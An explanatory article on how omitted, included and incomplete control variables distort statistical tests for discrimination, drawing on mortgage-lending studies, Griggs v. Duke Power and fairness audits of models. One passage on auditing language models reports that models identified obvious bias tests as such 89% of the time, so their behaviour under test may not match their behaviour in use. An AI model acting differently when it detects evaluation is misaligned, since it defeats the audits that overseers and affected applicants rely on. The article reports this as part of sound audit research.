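# Omitted, included and incomplete variable bias in tests for discrimination, and in fairness tests of models

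## How records of past decisions are used to test for discrimination

A statistical test for discrimination compares how a decision maker treated different groups of people. The decision may be a loan, a job offer, a salary, a police search or a criminal charge, and the decision maker may be a person, an institution or a computer model. Analysts can seldom run experiments on such decisions, so they often start from records of who applied, what the file contained and what happened. They then compare the groups after adjusting for facts that could explain a difference between them. Choosing these facts is the hard part, because an analyst may leave out a relevant fact, adjust for one that should not count, or rely on a poor record of a relevant one.

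A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for treating people differently. The list varies by statute. For US lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. A disparity is a difference between groups in how often they receive a given decision, whatever the cause.

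### Why a raw disparity settles little

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It approves 780 applicants from group A and 600 from group B, a disparity of 18 percentage points. The lender considers only whether an applicant's payment history is good or bad. In both groups, it approves 90% of applicants with good histories and 30% of those with bad ones.

| Payment history | A: applicants | A: approved | B: applicants | B: approved | Approval rate, both groups |
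|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 720 | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Bad | 200 | 60 | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | |

Applicants with the same history are equally likely to be approved whether they are from A or B. The whole gap in approvals comes from the groups' different mixes of good and bad histories. If B had the same mix as A, its approvals would rise from 600 to 780. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) points out that a group with more qualified members would receive more favorable decisions even without discrimination.

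Equal approval rates are not conclusive either. If this lender had approved 78% of both groups, it would have had to approve B's applicants more often than A's applicants with the same kind of history.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes the task as one of attribution. A gap between groups may come from a rule that uses the protected attribute outright, from the decision maker's goal, from the information available, or from differences that arose long before anyone applied. The paper illustrates these earlier differences with a group whose college applications are weaker because its schools have fewer resources. That may well be an injustice, but the admissions office did not necessarily commit it.

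### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. For government bodies, the Supreme Court asks, in Kleinberg and colleagues' paraphrase, whether officials chose a practice "because of, rather than in spite of" its adverse effects on a group. Disparate treatment does not require hostility. An employer who rejects women because women leave the workforce more often than men has treated them differently because of sex, even if the statistic is accurate.

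Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whether or not it is intended. It can come from a practice that looks neutral, such as a written examination for sales staff or a minimum running speed for police recruits. If the practice disproportionately excludes one group, the employer has to show that it is strongly connected to the requirements of the job. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and applies only under some statutes. For example, the CFPB concluded in 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate impact claims.

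To test for disparate treatment, an analyst would ideally compare two people who looked the same to the decision maker in every respect but group. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, define this comparison exactly. Their example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the suspect. An experimenter could not change the suspect's race but could change the word "white" to "Black" in the report. Let Y(b) be the prosecutor's decision if the report says the suspect is Black, and Y(w) the decision if the same report says "white", where 1 is a charge and 0 is no charge. Disparate treatment is then the average of Y(b) − Y(w) over all the cases that reach the prosecutor.

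Statisticians call an exact target of this sort an estimand. This one covers only the charging decision, not any earlier discrimination by the police in making arrests. Only one of the two decisions is ever made for a given suspect, so an analyst who has only records must estimate the other from different cases that match on everything else in the report.

Jung and colleagues argue that a test for disparate impact should compare people with similar qualifications for the purpose at hand, such as loan applicants equally likely to repay. Matching people on everything the decision maker saw is the wrong comparison, because it assumes that whatever the decision maker used was fair to use, which is what a disparate-impact claim disputes.

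If the hypothetical lender looks only at payment history, it applies one rule to everybody and there is no disparate treatment. The rule could still have a disparate impact, meaning an unjustified adverse effect on one group. The table can't settle this because it does not record who repaid. If applicants with bad histories default far more often than the others, the lender has a reason for approving 30% of them and 90% of the rest. If they repay nearly as often, refusing them does little to prevent defaults, and those refusals fall mostly on group B, with 350 of its applicants refused against 140 from group A.

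### What regression does

With a single yes-or-no fact, a table is enough. Real files hold dozens of facts, and analysts turn to regression, which fits an equation that predicts the outcome from several variables at once. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide to scientific evidence in US courts, illustrates it with salary data for 1,715 men and women from a sex-discrimination case against the *New York Times*, which ended in a settlement in 1978. With sex as the only variable, the fitted equation is

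salary = $30,449 + $10,979 × male

where *male* equals 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The equation gives the women's average, $30,449, and the men's, $41,428. The number that multiplies a variable is its coefficient, and with nothing else in the equation the coefficient on *male* is simply the raw gap. Adding years of experience, and the square of years because raises get smaller as careers go on, changes the result to

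salary = $14,085 + $2,323 × years − $36 × years² + $1,675 × male

For a woman with ten years of experience this comes to $33,715, and for a man with ten years, $35,390. The difference is $1,675 at every level of experience. The coefficient on group membership now gives the average gap between men and women with the same experience, which is what "holding experience constant" means. Experience is a control variable, also called a covariate. Adding it to the equation removed about 85% of the original gap.

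The second equation holds experience constant only arithmetically, and this relies on assumptions about the shape of the relationship between the variables. Here the assumption is that the gap between men and women is the same at every level of experience. An analyst who suspects that the gap widens with seniority can add an interaction term, the product of experience and sex. The coefficient on *male* then describes the gap only for people with no experience.

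The result of a test also depends on which outcome it uses. If women at a firm work fewer hours because they prefer to, the National Academies recommend using hourly pay. If short hours are part of the alleged discrimination, annual salary is the better choice, because hourly pay does not reflect the earnings women lose by working fewer hours.

For a yes-or-no decision the analyst can code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and the coefficients become differences in approval rates. The lender's records give

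approval = 0.78 − 0.18 × B

with no controls, where *B* equals 1 for applicants from group B, and

approval = 0.30 + 0.60 × good history + 0 × B

with payment history as a control. (Many studies use logistic regression instead, which works with the odds of approval. A negative coefficient on *B* would still mean a lower chance of approval for that group, other things equal.)

Analysts often see evidence of discrimination when the coefficient on group membership remains nonzero after they control for other variables. Jung and colleagues count hundreds of studies that take this approach in education, employment, policing and medicine. The extreme version is the kitchen-sink regression, which controls for every available variable. Jung and colleagues describe it as the standard statistical test for disparate treatment, though a plaintiff with an equal protection claim typically also needs documents,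 such as an acknowledgment of the motive.

People dispute how much such a coefficient proves. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, calls the test brittle, because in a rich enough dataset the other variables can jointly reconstruct the protected attribute. The coefficient on race may then be zero only because other variables carry the same information. The chapter also describes a typical argument over pay. One side finds a gap between men and women in equivalent positions, the other side makes it disappear by controlling for college grades and performance reviews, and the first side asks why the reviews differ by sex. More data will not settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about which variables to control for.

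### Testing a person and testing a model

Part of the trouble is that human decision makers are hard to examine. An analyst does not know everything a loan officer noticed about an applicant. The officer may not be candid about it, and Kleinberg and colleagues review much psychological research suggesting that the officer may not know either.

No one can observe how the same dealer would treat the same customer if only the customer's race were different, but experiments can approximate this comparison. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman trained 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, using a script and wearing similar clothes. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men did. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. *Testing discrimination in practice* reports that résumés with White-sounding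 names drew 50% more callbacks.

Someone testing a model knows its inputs and can change them and run the model again. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that reading the code is not enough, because in general one has to run an algorithm to find out what it will do. They separate the program that learns from past data, the "trainer", from the program it produces, the "screener", which scores each new applicant. A tester can check which data the trainer received and which outcome its builders chose for it to predict, then change one feature of an applicant and see whether the screener's score changes.

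Suppose the lender replaces its loan officers with a model that receives the group label along with the payment history. A tester could swap the label in each of the 2,000 files and count the decisions that change. The tester would then have the model's decision for every applicant under both labels, whereas records of human decisions contain only the decision made under the actual label. The tester wouldn't need to choose controls, because nothing else in the file changes.

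The method works only if somebody has kept the model and its training data. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and warn that without such safeguards, detecting discrimination could become harder than it is now. If a loan officer can override the score, the decision again depends partly on a person. Swapping a label also tests only for disparate treatment. To judge whether the weight a model gives to payment history is justified, the tester has to go back to the records to see who repaid.

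Rerunning a decision with only the applicant's race changed is harder with language models, which produce text in reply to written requests. A file written in ordinary prose may have no field for race, so testers usually vary the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied the paired-résumé method to fourteen models and found that only one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave White-coded names more callbacks than Black-coded ones, by 2.12 percentage points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) put 40,726 requests to five newer models about job, loan and medical-triage files that differed only in the applicant's name. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which is comparable to or larger than any demographic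 effect measured in the rankings. When asked the purpose of an obvious test of this kind, the models answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so their behavior under test may not match their behavior in use. The same request can also produce different answers even with the randomness setting at zero.

In one of their side experiments, the results appeared to turn against Black applicants when the instructions were reworded, by a raw difference of 0.32. But the names in the two groups had been attached to different applications, and on the applications the groups shared, the difference shrank to 0.01. This is the same problem of group makeup that arises with the lender, in an experiment designed to exclude it.

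### Three ways for the comparison to go wrong

Omitted-variable bias arises when the controls leave out a relevant fact that is correlated with group membership. Without the payment histories, an analyst would find an 18-point penalty against group B that the lender never imposed. Included-variable bias arises when a control has no legitimate bearing on the decision, or is given more weight than it deserves, and so hides part of the disparity being studied. Even if bad payment histories hardly predicted default, controlling for them would make the gap vanish. An incomplete variable is in the data but only partly measures what it is meant to, because of errors, coarse categories, missing values or the use of a stand-in. If the file has the wrong payment history for some applicants, controlling for it may remove only some of the 18 points.

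Omitted-variable bias is a standard term in econometrics. Jung and colleagues take the term "included-variable bias" from Ian Ayres, who also sent the testers to the car dealerships. Bias from incomplete variables has no settled name. Researchers usually discuss it as measurement error, missing data, or residual confounding, which is the distortion that remains after adjusting for an imperfect record of the relevant fact.

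## Omitted variables and how they distort a discrimination test

The error from leaving out a relevant fact depends on how much the fact affects the decision and how much more common it is in one group than in the other. For the hypothetical lender, a good payment history raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points, and good histories are 30 percentage points less common in group B. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is the whole raw gap.

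### The omitted-variable formula

With approval (D), membership of group B (B) and a good payment history (H) each coded as 1, and their opposites as 0, suppose the lender's decisions follow

D = α + γB + βH + e

Here γ is the gap between the groups among applicants with the same history, which is what the analyst wants to know, and β is the effect of a good history. The last term, e, is everything else that affects a decision. The derivation assumes that e averages zero in both groups, whatever the applicant's history.

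Now take the payment histories out of the file. Write h(A) and h(B) for the share of good histories in each group. The average approval rate is α + βh(A) in group A and α + γ + βh(B) in group B, so the difference is

raw gap = γ + β × [h(B) − h(A)]

Without the histories, the analyst gets this sum instead of γ, and the second term is the omitted-variable bias. For the lender, the sum is 0 + 0.60 × (0.50 − 0.80) = −0.18.

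Most regressions already contain some controls. The formula still works, but it then uses the group difference among applicants who match on those controls. If the file recorded income, and applicants with the same income had equally good histories regardless of group, controlling for income would remove the bias even though the histories were still missing.

With logistic regression the formula is only a guide, because odds do not average the way probabilities do. Suppose half of each group has a good history, so there is no group difference in history to cause bias. Suppose also that the lender halves group B's odds of approval at each level of history. Approval rates are 90% for group A and about 82% for group B with a good history, and 30% and about 18% without one. If the analyst ignores history, the rates are 60% and just under 50%, and B's odds are about 0.66 times A's instead of 0.5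 times. Adding a control can therefore change an odds ratio even if the control is unrelated to group membership.

### When an omission matters, and in which direction

Since the bias is a product, it is zero if either part is zero. Omitting a fact therefore biases the test only if the fact affects the decision and still differs between the groups after the analyst controls for the other variables. Jung and colleagues think both conditions hold in most studies, because recording everything relevant to a decision is usually too expensive and most of what goes unrecorded is at least weakly correlated with protected attributes.

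Experiments that assign race at random, such as the car-bargaining and résumé tests, remove the second condition because the other facts do not differ systematically between the groups. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that the estimate is then correct even if a control is missing, and that adding one only makes it more precise. The same holds for the experiment in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, which used language models as underwriters and varied race on otherwise identical applications. The models recommended denial more often for Black applicants.

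The direction of the bias depends on whether the missing fact helps or hurts applicants and on which group has more of it. If it helps applicants and the disadvantaged group has less of it, the raw gap exaggerates discrimination. If the disadvantaged group has more of it, the omission hides discrimination. For example, a second lender sees better payment histories in group B than in group A, but it approves B's applicants 18 points less often than A's applicants with the same history. B's better histories can offset that difference completely, leaving no gap in the raw approval rates.

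| Payment history | A: applicants | A: approved | B: applicants | B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 450 (90%) | 800 | 576 (72%) |
| Bad | 500 | 150 (30%) | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The raw gap is −0.18 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0. An analyst without the histories would find identical approval rates in the two groups and would probably drop the case.

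*Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (Domínguez, Grau and Vergara, 2022) studied a decade of Chilean court decisions about whether to hold defendants before trial. Judges released 84% of Chilean defendants and 77% of immigrants, a gap of 6.6 points before rounding. Immigrants had cleaner criminal records, which should have helped them. The gap grew to 8.6 points when the study controlled for the type of crime, the defendant's record, the judge's leniency, the quality of the attorney, and the court and period.

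Those clean records may be incomplete, since Chilean judges cannot see offenses committed abroad. Domínguez and colleagues therefore looked at how released defendants behaved. Controlling for type of crime, record and court, they found that immigrants were no more likely than Chileans to reoffend or miss a hearing. This makes hidden differences in risk an unlikely explanation, though the check relies on a statistical adjustment because only released defendants can do either.

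### The Boston mortgage study

The best-known dispute over omitted variables concerns American mortgages. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders report their applications to the government, and from 1990 the reports included the lender's decision and each applicant's race, sex and income. The reports showed that lenders turned down Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White ones. The industry answered that the reports lacked credit histories, debt burdens and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home).

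Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston responded to the objection by collecting the missing data. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) asked 131 lenders for 38 more pieces of information on every Black and Hispanic applicant from 1990 and on a random sample of White applicants. The form took lenders about an hour per loan. The final sample had 3,062 applications, 2,340 from White applicants and 722 from Black or Hispanic applicants.

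Before adjustment, the denial rates in this sample were 10.3% for White applicants and 28.1% for Black and Hispanic applicants, a gap of almost 18 points. The main regression controlled for housing costs and debts relative to income, wealth, three measures of credit history, the unemployment rate in the applicant's industry, self-employment, the loan-to-value ratio, refusal of mortgage insurance, neighborhood risk and the type of building. With these controls, the estimated denial rate for Black or Hispanic applicants with the same characteristics as the White applicants was 17%, compared with an actual White rate of 11%.

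The version that the *American Economic Review* published in 1996 is often cited with different numbers. The Boston Fed (2020) summary puts the adjusted gap in denial rates at just over 8 points, with 28% for Black and Hispanic applicants and 20% for White applicants with the same characteristics. The numbers differ partly because the 1992 figure applies the race effect to the typically stronger White applications, while the later one applies it to the weaker applications of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Those applications are more likely to be denied to begin with, so the same change in odds raises their denial rate by more percentage points.

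By either measure, the lenders were right about more than half the gap. The Boston data also show which omissions had mattered. The rates that Munnell and colleagues report imply that about 31% of Black and Hispanic applicants had a poor credit history, against 17% of White applicants, and credit problems strongly raised the chance of denial. Because credit history both differed between the groups and affected decisions, leaving it out had inflated the gap. Wealth differed even more, with a median of $39,000 for approved Black and Hispanic applicants and $93,000 for approved White applicants, but it had no significant effect on decisions. Lenders had said beforehand that they gave it little weight because it was hard to verify. The unemployment rate in an applicant's industry did affect decisions, but it was typically 3.2% in both groups, so omitting it would have done little harm.

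### What the critics said was missing

The study drew much criticism, often for omitting other variables. Browne and Tootell, two of the economists behind it, replied in 1995 that most of the supposedly missing information was already in the data. For example, critics had asked about co-signers, which one of the study's supplementary regressions included. Critics complained most often about the omission of the cash available at closing and the size of any gifts toward the down payment. The survey data included liquid assets, which had no significant effect, and whether the applicant had received a gift, which left the effect of race unchanged.

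A broader objection was that every borrower is unique, and that the estimated effect of race might reflect many small peculiarities that no survey could record. Browne and Tootell answered that nobody had explained why the peculiarities of Black and Hispanic applicants should be less favorable than those of otherwise similar White applicants. The critics had argued that the omitted variables affect lending decisions, which is the formula's first condition, but had neglected the second, that these variables are correlated with race.

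A regression's poor fit does not by itself show that omitted variables bias its race coefficient. Glennon and Stengel (1994), in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*, showed that the Boston model predicted about 90% of decisions correctly, but that predicting approval for every applicant would have been correct 85.5% of the time. The model identified only 35% of the denials. Unrecorded facts could therefore have influenced many decisions, but they would bias the race coefficient only if they differed by race among applicants who matched on the controls.

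Glennon and Stengel, economists at a federal bank regulator, re-ran the analysis on the 2,932 applications released to the public, tried other specifications and corrected the more obvious data errors. They gave the result "a qualified confirmation", attributing about half the gap to the characteristics of applicants and properties and half to different treatment by race. Bostic (1997), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, found significant racial differences only among "marginal" applicants, and none among those with higher incomes or no credit problems. This fits the original study, in which lenders approved 97% of Black and Hispanic applicants with unblemished credentials. But fewer than a fifth of all borrowers had unblemished credentials, so lenders had discretion over most applications.

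Others rejected the finding altogether. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, reported that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they removed the worst irregularities in the data. Harrison (1998), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, blamed the finding on invalid statistical methods and also found no significant evidence of discrimination. But HUD's *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination in America*, a review for the US housing department, concluded from a re-analysis that the data and statistical problems critics had raised could not explain the differences.

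The omitted-variable criticism looks like the weakest of these, because the survey was thorough and the critics proposed few variables to add. The complaints about data quality are harder to dismiss, because the Boston economists never saw the loan files and relied on what lenders entered on the form. One bank had recorded 51 White applicants as Hispanic before correcting the entries.

### Public data and the missing credit scores

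Most later studies have used the public data, because few researchers can send a questionnaire to 131 lenders. In 2018 the journalist Emmanuel Martinez reported that Black applicants in Philadelphia were almost three times as likely as White applicants to be refused a mortgage. The industry objected that the analysis omitted the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio and the credit score. The government then began to publish the first two, and Martinez did another analysis at The Markup, a news organization.

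*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) analyzed 2,433,071 applications from 2019 for conventional loans to buy a home. The regression had 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, property value, both of the newly published ratios, and characteristics of the lender and neighborhood. Compared with similar White applicants, Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be denied, Native American applicants 1.7 times, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants 1.5 times and Latino applicants 1.4 times. In a simpler comparison of applicants whose debt payments took up less than half their income, lenders approved about 80% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants.

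The phrase "times as likely" can mislead here because the regression gives ratios of odds, not probabilities. If a White applicant has a 10% chance of denial, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives a chance of about 17%, which is 1.7 times as high. The gap between the two ratios grows as denial becomes more common. Martinez also describes the applicants with the heaviest debts as nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy ratios. That could be true of probabilities only if almost none of the second group were denied.

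The analysis still lacked credit scores. The Mortgage Bankers Association complained that it ignored credit scores and credit histories, and said that regulators do not consider the disclosure data sufficient to assess fair lending. CBS News reported that the American Bankers Association made the same objection and also complained that government-backed loans were excluded. Lenders do report credit scores to the government, but it withholds them from the public for privacy reasons. In *Dozens of Mortgage Lenders Showed Significant Disparities. Here Are the Worst* (2021), The Markup replied that the disparities remained when regulators did their own analysis with credit scores.

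That reply answers only part of the objection. Some gap may well remain, but the odds ratio of 1.8 would still be too high if credit scores affect decisions and Black applicants have lower scores on average. Only someone with the confidential records could calculate by how much.

### The same market with fuller records

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential version of the 2018 and 2019 disclosure data, which includes credit scores and is available to economists in the Federal Reserve System. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Black applicants' average credit score was over 40 points lower than that of White applicants, so the industry had been right that omitting credit scores would exaggerate the gap.

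The controls included the credit score, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, and the recommendation of the automated underwriting system, a program that government-related mortgage institutions use to assess applications without considering race or neighborhood. After adjustment, the gap was 2 points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Bhutta and colleagues contrast this with two recent studies that did not control for credit scores. One found gaps of 7 to 10 points, and the other found a Black–White gap of 7 points. The studies differ in other ways too, but the missing credit scores and other underwriting facts probably account for much of the difference between 7 points and 2.

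The researchers then asked whether even the 2 points came from something missing from their data, such as savings. The automated systems do not use race, yet they recommended approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White applicants with the same recorded risk factors. The systems must have been using information that the researchers did not have.

A second test compared lenders. If an unrecorded risk factor explains the remaining gap, the gap should be larger at lenders that weigh the factor more heavily, because β in the formula differs between lenders while the group difference stays the same. Bhutta and colleagues measured each lender's strictness by how often it refused White applicants with given characteristics. Stricter lenders had larger racial gaps, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. This pattern could also arise if strict lenders were more prejudiced.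 But the stricter lenders' loans performed better than the recorded facts would predict, which suggests that they were screening for real risk.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) conclude that the remaining 1 to 2 points overstate unequal treatment, a conclusion they kept in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*. They attribute the difference from the 8 points found in Boston to better compliance with the law since 1990, not to a difference in method. Their result concerns disparate treatment in the lending decision itself. They also found that lenders gave Black and Hispanic borrowers poorer service, and they warn that the stricter standards may be hard to justify where the government bears most of the credit risk.

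Some recent analyses still omit the key variables. *Persistent Racial Disparities in U.S. Home Mortgage Lending* (2025), a preprint, covers nearly one million applications from 2007 to 2016 and finds large gaps after matching on income, loan amount and geography. The public data for those years included neither credit scores nor debt-to-income ratios, so the estimate is open to the same objection lenders raised in Boston more than thirty years ago.

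### Why adding controls need not reduce the bias step by step

Adding a control does not always bring an estimate closer to the truth, though the mortgage studies may suggest that it does. When several variables are omitted, the total bias is the sum of their separate contributions, and contributions with opposite signs partly cancel. Controlling for one of these variables can remove the offset and leave the estimate more biased than before.

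Suppose the first lender, which does not discriminate, also approves self-employed applicants 30 percentage points less often than others with the same payment history. Forty percent of group A and 10% of group B are self-employed, and within each group self-employment is unrelated to payment history. Approval rates are then 66% for group A and 57% for group B. Omitting payment history contributes −18 points to the raw gap, and omitting self-employment contributes +9.

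| Controls | Estimated gap (B − A) | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9 points | 0 |
| Self-employment only | −18 points | 0 |
| Self-employment and payment history | 0 | 0 |

Adding a legitimate control doubled the error. An analyst who stopped at the second row could truthfully report that the gap grew after adjustment, but would be further from the right answer than one who made no adjustment.

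A milder version of this occurred in Boston. Self-employment raised the chance of denial by 35%, and about 13% of White applicants were self-employed, compared with 7.5% of Black and Hispanic applicants. Controlling for self-employment alone should therefore have widened the racial gap, while controlling for credit history should have narrowed it. The race coefficient also rose when Munnell and colleagues added a separate variable for each of more than 500 neighborhoods. They suggest this was because buying in a neighborhood with many minority residents hurt White applicants relatively more. It raised the denial rate from 10% to 16% for White applicants and from 25% to 33% for Black and Hispanic applicants.

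How a control moves the coefficient is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs in the regression. Browne and Tootell warned that people who doubt a finding of discrimination will search for variables that shrink it, and will accept whatever works as the "true" explanation without asking why it should matter. In their own survey data, for example, lenders reported whether each applicant's credit history had met the institution's guidelines. Adding these answers reduced the race coefficient from 0.62 to 0.47. But lenders had answered after deciding on the loan, and they recorded some refused applicants with virtually no credit problems as having failed the guidelines. The answers depended partly on the loan-to-value ratio, which has nothing to do with credit history, and they were strongly correlated with race.

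The Chilean estimate may have a similar problem. When Domínguez and colleagues dropped the controls for court and period, the gap between immigrants and Chileans rose from 8.6 to 10.3 points. Those controls did little to account for differences in risk. The researchers suspect that immigrants' cases went disproportionately to stricter courts. If so, comparing defendants only within the same court removes part of the disadvantage the study was meant to measure.

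## Included variables and how they hide unjustified disparities

Included-variable bias comes from controlling for a variable that should not count, or should count for less. Ian Ayres, a law professor, explains it with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established the disparate impact doctrine.

### The diploma rule at Duke Power

The Duke Power Company openly discriminated by race at its power station in Draper, North Carolina, until 1965, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Black employees could work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. Since 1955 the company had required a high school diploma from new employees in every department except Labor. When it dropped the racial restriction, it extended the diploma rule to anyone who wanted to transfer out of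 Labor.

In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate in Duke Power's high school diploma requirement, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court held that good intentions were not enough, and that Duke Power had not shown the requirement to be related to the job. The company had never properly studied whether graduates did the work better. White employees without diplomas, hired before the requirement, performed satisfactorily and were promoted about as often as other White employees.

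Suppose an employer with such a rule considers 1,000 White men and 1,000 Black men who match the census figures, and accepts everyone with a diploma and no one else. It accepts 340 White men and 120 Black men, a gap of 22 percentage points. A regression that controls for the diploma compares Black and White men with the same diploma status. Their acceptance rates are identical, so the coefficient on race is zero. The control has removed the effect of the rule that the plaintiffs were challenging. Jung and colleagues quote Ayres's comment that this zero is "in no way" inconsistent with the claim that the diploma requirement excluded Black workers.

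Congress reaffirmed the disparate impact doctrine in 1991. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) describes a later executive order in which President Trump condemned the doctrine and directed agencies to stop using it. An executive order does not repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue employers for disparate impact.

### A control that makes a real gap vanish

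A third hypothetical lender ignores payment histories and considers where applicants live. It approves 80% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% of those from the south. In group A, 90% of applicants live in the north, compared with 40% in group B. Postcode does not predict repayment, and the two groups are equally likely to repay.

| Area | A: applicants | A: approved | B: applicants | B: approved |
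|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 720 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| South | 100 | 40 (40%) | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

The raw gap is 20 points. Within each area the two groups have the same approval rate, so a regression that controls for postcode gives

approval = 0.40 + 0.40 × north + 0 × B

An analyst who stopped there would wrongly clear the lender of discrimination, because the lender's stricter treatment of the south has no basis in repayment and falls mostly on group B.

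The omitted-variable formula applies to this lender just as it did to the one that looked at payment history. The gap is 0 + 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.90) = −0.20. The analyst was right to remove the second term for payment history if bad histories predict default, but for postcode that term is the unjustified disparity. Because the arithmetic is the same, the analyst cannot distinguish the two cases using only records of applications and approvals, and also needs to know who repaid.

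Many facts fall between these extremes. Let β be the weight that the lender gives to a fact, and β\* the weight that its legitimate purpose would justify. The gap left to explain is then

unjustified gap = γ + (β − β\*) × [h(B) − h(A)]

where γ is again the gap between applicants who match on the fact, and h is the share of each group that has it. Controlling for the fact in the usual way assumes that β\* equals β, so that whatever weight the lender chose was fair. Leaving the fact out assumes that β\* is zero. If repayment records justified only 40 of the 60 points that the first lender attached to a good payment history, the unjustified gap would be 0.20 × (−0.30), or 6 of the original 18 points.

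### Three reasons to suspect a control

A control may be a proxy for the protected attribute. Jung and colleagues give the example of vocal register, which carries information about gender. If an employer turns away applicants with high voices, a regression that controls for register will show little or no effect of gender, because the employer's aversion to women now appears in the coefficient on voice. (If the employer pays no attention to voices, the control does less harm. The estimate for gender is still correct on average, but it is imprecise because few men and women have the same register.)

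Most proxies are harder to classify. In a segregated city, a postcode carries information about race, but Jung and colleagues point out that it may also be legitimately relevant to the decision. If it is, an analyst who excludes it because it is a proxy for race risks omitted-variable bias.

A control may also be a consequence of earlier discrimination. The diploma was one, because Black workers in North Carolina had gone to inferior segregated schools. In some cases the defendant may have caused the difference. In *The Rise and (Potential) Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation*, Ayres, Klein and West describe a lawsuit over 5.65 million Wells Fargo mortgages. The bank calculated a base price from each borrower's credit characteristics, then let its staff and brokers add a markup and earn commission on it. Howell Jackson, the plaintiffs' expert, compared the annual percentage rate (the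 yearly cost of a loan, including fees) paid by Black and White borrowers.

| Controls | Black–White gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Month and credit score | 0.26 |
| All recorded underwriting variables | 0.10 |

The first figure is too high as a measure of unjustified cost, since lenders have good reason to charge people with low credit scores more. But the last may be too low. Its controls included features of the loan, such as the documentation type and the length of any prepayment penalty, as well as features of the borrower. In a separate investigation, the Justice Department found that the odds of getting a subprime loan instead of a prime one were 2.9 times as high for Black borrowers who went through brokers as for similar White borrowers. If brokers steered Black borrowers into loans with worse terms, then controlling for those terms counts part of the harm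 as a justified difference. Even with all the controls, Jackson put the cost to Black and Hispanic borrowers at $627 million over five years.

A control may be relevant but have too much influence on the decision. A lender can reasonably charge more for a loan that costs more to arrange, but this does not justify charging several times the extra cost.

These problems can overlap. A postcode may be a proxy for race, partly a result of past segregation, and slightly informative about risk.

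### Why the two legal tests need different controls

To test the postcode lender for disparate treatment, an analyst should control for postcode, because the address is part of the file and only the group should change. The estimate of zero is correct, because an applicant from the south would have had a 40% chance of approval in either group.

In a test for disparate impact, the use of postcode is itself under challenge, so the analyst has to leave postcode out and compare people who are equally likely to repay. This gives an estimate of −20 points, which is also correct. Bornholz and Heckman (2004), in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, quote Ayres as saying that excluding nonracial factors is "inappropriate in disparate treatment tests" but "necessary in disparate impact tests".

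A control variable can hide intentional discrimination as well as unintended effects if the decision maker chose a rule in order to exclude a group. Under redlining, lenders and federal insurers refused mortgages in minority neighborhoods. Jung and colleagues note that a regression that controls for neighborhood would find no discrimination in this case, even though lenders and insurers used the neighborhood rule to discriminate.

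Bhutta and colleagues found a 2-point gap in mortgage approvals after controlling for the recommendation of an automated underwriting system. Controlling for that recommendation means assuming that the system's own rules are justified, so the gap does not show whether the lending rules are justified.

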